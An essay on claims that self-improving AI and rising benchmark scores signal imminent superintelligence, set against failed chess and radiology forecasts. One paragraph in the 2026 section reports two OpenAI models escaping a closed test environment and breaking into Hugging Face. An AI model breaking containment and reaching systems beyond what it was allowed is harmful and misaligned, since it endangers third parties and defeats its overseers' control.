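# Self-improving AI and benchmark scores as evidence of imminent superintelligence: the claims, the critique and the record of earlier forecasts

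## The two claims and what each would have to show

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that work. Many people who build AI, and some who only study it, expect this process to take over most of AI research within a few years and to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They often also claim that AI systems' rising scores on standard tests show that superintelligence is close. Critics answer that observers interpreted earlier test results, from chess to radiology, in the same way, and that their forecasts failed.

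The two claims need different proof. The argument for self-improvement dates from 1965 and does not rely on test scores. A rising score does not by itself show whether machines can design better machines.

### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, proposed a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first step follows from the definition, but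 an explosion also depends on how much better each machine is than its designer and how long the design takes, both of which Good left open. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good as a forecaster but hardly against his argument, since the argument only describes what would follow once the machine existed. His expectation that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has aged better.

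Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, quoted Good's argument and date in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop applying. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years. If the forecast failed, Vinge wrote, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and no runaway would follow. The forecast's weak point was the uncertainty about how much further hardware had to improve. By Vinge's account, some participants at a 1992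 workshop put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others thought the gap might be as wide as ten. At one doubling every eighteen months, those two estimates differ by about thirty-five years, so the date could be wrong by decades even if hardware kept improving at that rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. He thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate that produced Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement*, replied that economists already had models of products that improve, and that the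 ease of improving the parts of a mind was what was in dispute. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out if it leads to less than one. The corresponding number for AI is the return on intellectual work that a system puts back into improving AI. Yudkowsky distinguished a fizzle, a "combustion" in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and an explosion. He defended the third, but admitted that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

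### The claims in 2026

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk made the same claim in a post on X (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In May, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had put humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" (The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*).

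Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is poor evidence for the claim. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in shows skill at attacking computers and a failure of containment, but it does not show whether AI systems are producing better AI systems.

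It is also unclear what Altman was asserting. Vinge's singularity is a break after which prediction fails. Altman had argued in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that the change would come gradually, and Fortune (2025) noted at the time that he was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, on the gradual reading, each new capability can be taken as another sign that the transformation has begun. Such a claim is hard to refute and therefore has little content. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and he seems right about that.

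Riemer and Peter (2026), two professors at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. According to The Week's summary, they argue that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so the two are not advancing along a single scale. They also argue that people easily imagine a mind catching up with them because AI talks as they do. This is a good reason not to read one impressive feat as a general advance, but it does not settle whether AI can improve AI, since a system with such uneven abilities could still be good at AI research.

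The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he also said, in remarks quoted by The Week, that current systems lack continual learning. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Those weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model does not improve itself as it works.

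That limit makes it less plausible that a lone program could rewrite its own mind overnight. But a model with fixed weights can still write code and run experiments to train a successor, which has new weights. Good had this second arrangement in mind when he wrote of machines designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) counts both as recursive self-improvement, whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. In the second case, each round of improvement depends on a laboratory's staff and supply of chips, and takes as long as the laboratory needs to produce the new system.

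Some versions of the claim are more definite than Altman's. The philosopher Dan Williams doubts the claim but states it fairly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, this will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Some proponents give dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), wrote in November 2026 that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away, and that AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030 or sooner. Patel's forecast is a better claim to examine than "we are in the singularity" because events can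 prove it wrong.

### From a test score to a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain five hundred programming problems, each with an automatic check, and the score would be the share that a system solves. Every test also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its task, tools and memory, and the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and they then look for a harder one.

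Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A test of "reasoning", for example, may instead reward remembering similar questions. AI adds a complication, according to Salvaggio, because the benchmarks behind much of the current excitement favour problems whose answers a program can check, and AI companies now train their models on similar problems, rewarding text that leads to a correct answer. The gains are real but concentrated where answers are easy to check, and Salvaggio concludes that they need not extend to the other abilities an AI would need to drive its own improvement.

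To turn scores into a forecast, an analyst plots them against the systems' release dates, fits a curve, and extends it to a level chosen in advance, such as that of a human expert. The forecast is the date when the curve reaches that level. Some measures suit this better than percentages, which stop at a hundred. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Williams cites a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Going from a horizon of one working day to one working month, about twenty times as long, takes a little over four doublings, which is about thirty months at the older rate but seventeen at a doubling every four months.

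Even a correct curve gives only a date for a score. Getting from the score to a transformed world takes five steps.

1. The score reflects the ability the test is named for. If the model met the questions in training, or the harness supplied part of the skill, the number may be accurate and its label wrong.
2. That ability carries over to work nobody scores. Much of research has no answer key: somebody has to decide which question deserves the next month.
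3. The curve continues. Something produced the past gains, whether computing power, data or better methods, and it has to keep growing or give way to something as good.
4. AI speeds up AI research enough for each generation to speed up the next. A single boost, however large, would not do.
5. The resulting systems change the world quickly. Forecasters speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Electricity took decades to alter how people lived, and this step requires AI to be much faster.

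The benchmark claim covers steps 1 to 3, and the self-improvement claim is step 4. A critic can dispute any one of the five steps without disputing the others. If someone shows that a model had memorised a benchmark's answers, step 1 fails for that benchmark, and so does any forecast based on those scores. Good's argument is unaffected because it never relied on them. An economist who thinks hospitals and ministries will adopt AI slowly is disputing step 5 and can accept the first four. Supporters also need evidence for each step. A perfect score on a mathematics test, for example, is no evidence for step 4 until somebody shows that AI research needs that kind of mathematics and is short of it.

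Critics who bring up chess or radiology are arguing from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. The comparison is only useful to the extent that the steps in the old and new arguments match. If an old forecast failed because the tested skill covered a small part of a job, that failure is evidence about step 2 but little evidence about whether a curve will bend. Williams, himself a sceptic, thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the predicted change, not its direction.

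### Four outcomes that share a name

Vocabulary causes the most trouble in step 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, and that on some definitions almost any technology in human history would qualify. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to cover everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and loops that quickly fizzle out as well as those that explode. The term can refer to at least four different outcomes.

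In the mildest case, AI helps with research. Ord's examples include an AI-designed method for multiplying matrices more efficiently, and models that help write the code for new AI systems. The usual measure of such help is uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's or developer's output. Even large uplift may not bring the next model sooner. If experiments are already waiting for computing power, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue. Computing power is then the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits progress even when other inputs are plentiful.

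Acceleration means that AI capabilities improve faster than before, whatever the cause. A company can accelerate progress by buying more chips. METR reported both an acceleration and a likely cause in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mainly because of AI.

A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes this from two conditions that people mistake for it. The first is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return as its inputs, and AI has had those for a long time. The second is full automation of AI research. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if improvements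 became harder to find faster than its AIs became better at finding them. It will be hard to tell from observation alone whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI companies keep adding chips and staff, and the definition concerns what would happen if they stopped adding them.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, compounding rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky distinguished it from a general economic speed-up. In Hanson's model of an economy run on copies of human minds, for example, output doubles within months even though no mind is smarter than a person. In some formal models of an explosion, capability reaches infinity in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. An acceleration can also sustain itself without coming near an explosion. If each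 generation of AI brought the same gain as the last and arrived one day sooner, with no added staff or chips, the process would meet the definition of self-sustaining, but hardly anyone would notice it for years.

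## Chess as a test of machine intelligence, 1957 to 1997

Chess is the oldest of the cases that critics bring up. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In its published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four forecasts for the decade to 1967:

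1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

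Simon also made a larger, undated claim in the speech. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### The evidence behind the forecasts

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's reasons at length. Simon defined a well-structured problem as one that people can state in numbers and solve by a known method of calculation. Most of the problems that executives face, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, are ill-structured. Simon thought computers had begun to solve these too, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". They included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that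 designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina.

Simon's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, by trial and error guided by heuristics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that the logician Hao Wang had since written a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Proving the theorems therefore did not require the humanlike method that the Logic Theorist was supposed to demonstrate.

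The chess results were weaker. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. The following year Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own chess program in 1958, after the forecast, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. In October 1960 that program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. By 1963 Newell, Shaw and Simon were calling all three programs mediocre. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a reader who knew chess well, had seen the papers behind the forecast and laughed at it.

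Some reports of success also became exaggerated as people repeated them. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby announced that a geometry program had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT who opposed Dreyfus's argument, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the proof came from a meeting in 1956, where researchers tried out some of Marvin Minsky's rules by hand before anyone had written the program.

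### Why chess stood for intelligence

Early AI researchers believed that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. The same history adds that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Newell and Simon had another reason to think that a method that worked on logic or chess might work on other things. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus (the philosopher Hubert and his brother Stuart), Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that the symbols inside a computer could stand for anything in the real world.

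The number of possible move sequences in chess made the idea more plausible. Papert estimated that a player has about thirty legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. No computer of the 1950s could do that in the time a game allows. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers well under a hundred positions before a move, so a good player must have some way of picking out the few moves worth considering. If a program could play well only by having the same ability, then a champion program would contain a general method for judging what is relevant, which would be useful in almost any field.

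The argument was reasonable, but its premise that a machine could not play well without that kind of judgment was false. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Its special-purpose chips examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. At that speed 729 million sequences take less than eight seconds, and Deep Blue could skip lines of play that were already worse than one it had found. It scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features such as material, king safety and pawn placement. IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, set most of the weights in that formula by hand. The design was built for chess and could not be used for unrelated work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

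### How the forecasts turned out

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, if one counts a match in which Kasparov's title was not at stake.

When the forecast about the theorem came true depends on how much of the discovery the computer has to make. A generous reading puts it in 1976, nine years late, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four colour theorem. Varsity's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* calls this the earliest and most famous proof to rely on a computer. However, people had stated the theorem long before, and Appel and Haken devised the strategy, leaving the computer to check a very large number of cases. A program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory came closer in 1996. It found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s, though a person had still chosen the question.

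There is no clear date on which the music forecast was met, because Simon did not say how many critics would have to agree, and he already had a "competent judge" who found the Illinois computer's counterpoint aesthetically interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by David Cope's composing program EMI and took it for genuine Bach. This came close to testing the forecast, but a concert audience is not a body of critics, and imitating Bach is easier than writing something new that critics admire.

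The psychology forecast failed. Psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing, but most of their theories did not become programs in 1967 or later. Newell worked on the problem for the rest of his life and, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), concentrated increasingly on the inflexibility that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

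Simon went further, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the remark to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also shows that Simon went on to say people would keep their advantage in jobs with "relatively rough" surroundings or face-to-face contact, and therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But that qualification is about which jobs would be profitable to automate. It doesn't withdraw the prediction about what machines would be able to do, which proved wrong whether the twenty years are counted from 1960 or 1965.

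The most extravagant forecast of the period comes from a disputed quotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, and that within months it would educate itself to genius level and beyond. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". His denial has some support because the article's author, Brad Darrach, made other errors, misspelling the name of the robot he was writing about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Critics can instead cite what Minsky himself wrote in 1967, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

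### The first-step fallacy

Counting progress on the easy part of a problem as a fraction of the whole became known as the first-step fallacy. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, recognized the error early. Researchers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced the words of one language with those of another, and many concluded that a working translator was close. Bar-Hillel replied that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" left over were very hard.

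Suppose a task has a hundred problems: eighty take a month each and twenty take ten years each. A team that starts with the easy ones will solve 80% of the problems in under seven years, but will have done only about 3% of the work. Anyone who extrapolates from that pace will expect the team to finish within two more years.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon, which is the best-known image of the fallacy. He found the same sequence in game playing, theorem proving and translation: early success on simple tasks, a burst of optimism, then diminishing returns.

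The fallacy undermines a forecast without supporting the opposite one. Early success on easy problems is little evidence of how much work remains, but the method may still be the right one. In chess it was, since programs that searched more positions kept getting stronger until one of them beat Kasparov. The researchers' mistake was to think that success at chess would bring them to general machine intelligence.

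In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers readily match adults at board games and intelligence tests, but that it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find perception and movement effortless because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on them, and find abstract reasoning hard because it is very recent by comparison. Others had noticed parts of the pattern long before, including Simon, in his point about "rough" surroundings. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in a discussion quoted by Muehlhauser that long calculations were easy for computers but pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult.

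The paradox matters for testing because people usually pick tasks that separate clever people from ordinary ones. Chess does that well, but it is a poor guide to how much of human ability a machine has, because it leaves out the things that everyone can do. Moravec was still optimistic that machines would acquire those abilities, and he forecast human-level AI by extrapolating the growth in computing power.

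### Disappointment and funding

Five American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The US government responded to this gap between forecasts and results by cancelling its funding for translation projects.

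The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. His 1973 report argued that AI had not delivered what its founders promised, largely because methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities explodes. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of the report. The government restored the money in the 1980s.

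Muehlhauser warns against oversimplifying this history. Some histories date the start of an "AI winter" to 1973, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the prospect of commercial applications kept total funding up. The early optimism was not a consensus either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

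### The sceptics' forecasts

Dreyfus made forecasts too, and some of them failed as plainly as Simon's. He thought digital computers could handle rote tasks and simple formal ones such as logic and checkers, but could handle chess and Go only to a small extent. He considered translating natural language in context and recognising distorted patterns to be beyond them altogether, and thought real progress on these would require machines "of an entirely different sort". In his view, expecting otherwise "borders on self-delusion".

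Dreyfus also wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) goes through the game move by move. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs and had predicted nothing. That is a fair defence, and a loss by a self-described "rank amateur" does not refute a philosophical position. Papert's reply is harder to answer. He argued that if Dreyfus did not count Greenblatt's program as a significant development, he was claiming only that machines would not be superhuman, which did not contradict those who expected machines to reach ordinary human competence. If Dreyfus did count it, his method had been wrong about the limits of machines, and nobody had reason to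 trust it elsewhere.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue, a digital computer with far more capacity than those machines, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Programs running on digital computers now also translate ordinary prose well enough for everyday use.

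Muehlhauser nevertheless judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He reads "digital computer" as Dreyfus's loose shorthand for a digital computer programmed with the methods of the time, in which people wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. AlphaGo fits this reading rather well. Dreyfus had argued that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board and only then count out the possibilities. AlphaGo zeroed in with neural networks that had learned from millions of positions which moves looked promising, rather than with rules written by programmers. Deep Blue does not fit the reading, because it counted out possibilities on an enormous scale using a formula that people had written, which is close to what Dreyfus said would never be enough. Dreyfus was right that human players do something other than search,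 but this did not mean that a machine had to do it too.

### Where the inference broke

Simon and the early chess programmers made the same mistake in the other direction. They assumed that a machine could reach championship play only by using the abilities people use, so its play would be evidence of those abilities. Of the five steps from a test score to a transformed world, this inference fails at step 2, which goes from the tested skill to everything else. It fails at step 1 if chess is treated as a test of intelligence, as many people treated it, rather than of chess skill. The objection applies to a newer test only if a machine can also pass that test without the ability it is named for.

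Step 3, the continuing curve, held up better than Simon's critics expected, though progress took four times as long as he allowed. Simon and Newell had no real curve to extend, only a handful of programs, most of them a year or two old, and an impression that research was moving fast. Dreyfus had equally little evidence when he took nine years of poor chess programs as a sign that the boundary was near. Chess offers almost no evidence on step 4, whether AI can speed up its own improvement, because people made each program better than the last, and a program that could only play chess could not help them.

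## Radiology and driverless cars: from test results to forecasts about jobs

Simon's chess forecast was about what a machine could do. By the 2010s forecasters were also using measured performance to predict the end of whole occupations, and radiology became the best-known case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans at the same tasks within five years, or ten at most. Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, quotes him giving the same two time frames. The deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

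The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images without human help from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is more or less the whole job. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified just as the forecast fell due, but would have been redundant only if hospitals needed radiologists just to read images.

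### The scores behind the forecast

Hinton had good reason to be impressed by image recognition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first result better than the human score on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. A system can give up to five labels for each photograph, and its answer counts as an error only if all of them are wrong. The paper's system had an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for humans. The human figure came mainly from one trained annotator, and many of the categories are breeds of dog, which most people cannot tell apart. The result still showed that a network could learn fine visual distinctions from enough labelled examples, and hospitals had plenty of labelled images.

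The X-ray result that writers cite most often came a year after Hinton's statement. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on nearly 100,000 chest X-rays, and compared it with four Stanford radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 images. They scored each reader by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that show pneumonia) and recall (the share of pneumonia images that the reader flags):

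F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of them scored 0.442. These scores are low, since a model whose precision and recall were both 0.435 would miss more than half of the cases, and more than half of its positive diagnoses would be wrong.

The scores are low partly because the radiologists disagreed with one another. The team had no confirmed diagnoses for the test images, so it scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists' labels in turn, and each radiologist against the labels of the other three and CheXNet. The scores therefore measure agreement, and a radiologist could have been right about a patient and still been marked wrong. The radiologists also saw only a frontal view and no patient history, although the paper reports that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. Deena Mousa,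 in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, writes that CheXNet is more accurate than a panel of board-certified radiologists. The test doesn't support a claim that strong, because CheXNet was compared with the average of only four radiologists, one of whom scored higher than it did.

### What happened to radiologists

AI companies did produce the tools. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. It authorised 331 AI devices in 2025. The vendor guide IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of September 4, 2026.

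Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients, because nearly all of these products only had to match something already on the market. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, researchers who reviewed 1,357 cleared devices found three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

Meanwhile the profession grew. The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Training programmes offered 1,129 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, when they filled 98% of them (AuntMinnie, 2026). Students have shown some signs of hesitation, as *Match Day 2025* (Radiology Business, 2025) noted fewer applicants in a year with a record number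 of posts. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations. The San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 technologists to operate the scanners, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa, using an earlier figure of $520,000, puts the rise since 2015 at 48%. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade, so the real gain was much smaller. Even so, pay rose in real terms in an occupation that had been forecast to disappear.

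In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists.

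Some hospital managers think the original forecast was wrong only about timing. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but disagrees with him.

### Why good scores did not empty the reading rooms

The tests were narrow. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, and Mousa writes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Developers tend to build their datasets from clear cases, leaving out blurred images and uncertain diagnoses, which makes the tests easier than a radiologist's work. In 2024, 38% of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites had been tested at a single hospital. One radiologist told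 Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Models often performed worse on X-rays from hospitals not represented in their training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

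The combined model's score dropped at Indiana because its earlier score of 0.931 partly measured how well it told the other two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. A network could exploit this difference, since Zech and colleagues found that one could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. On each hospital's images separately, the combined model scored only 0.805 and 0.733, so it had not become worse at reading X-rays when tested on images from Indiana. The inference from its score had already failed at step 1 of the five steps from a score to a transformed world.

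To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. Performance was significantly worse at a new site in three of the five comparisons, but not in the other two.

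Doctors can also use a tool less well in a clinic than in a trial. Computer aids for reading mammograms did well in trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 American radiologists were using them on about 74% of mammograms. But Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, readers given the computer's prompts found barely half of the malignancies, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%, apparently because the first group took a lack of prompts as reassurance. These programs were far cruder than today's networks, so their error rates are out of date, but doctors may still be reassured when a program flags nothing. Curtis Langlotz, who helped to write the CheXNet paper, told Knowable Magazine that even a system more reliable than a radiologist on average will make some mistakes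 that a human would not.

The next obstacle, which better software would not remove, is that radiologists do more than read images. In a 2012 study at three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI did all of the reading and took up none of their time, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). That is a large gain, but most of the job would remain. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. The forecast is much more threatening for those radiologists.

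Payment rules, liability and regulation also limit the use of software without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Malpractice insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, so many of their contracts exclude diagnoses made by software alone. The few autonomous products work within tight limits. IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the disease and must reject poor-quality photographs. Its maker reimburses clinics for damage caused by the program's mistakes. A Spanish radiologist in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says that the law in Europe requires a radiologist to supervise the software.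 The rules may loosen, since a discussion paper described in FDA (2026) considers testing the competence of generative-AI devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test that of doctors.

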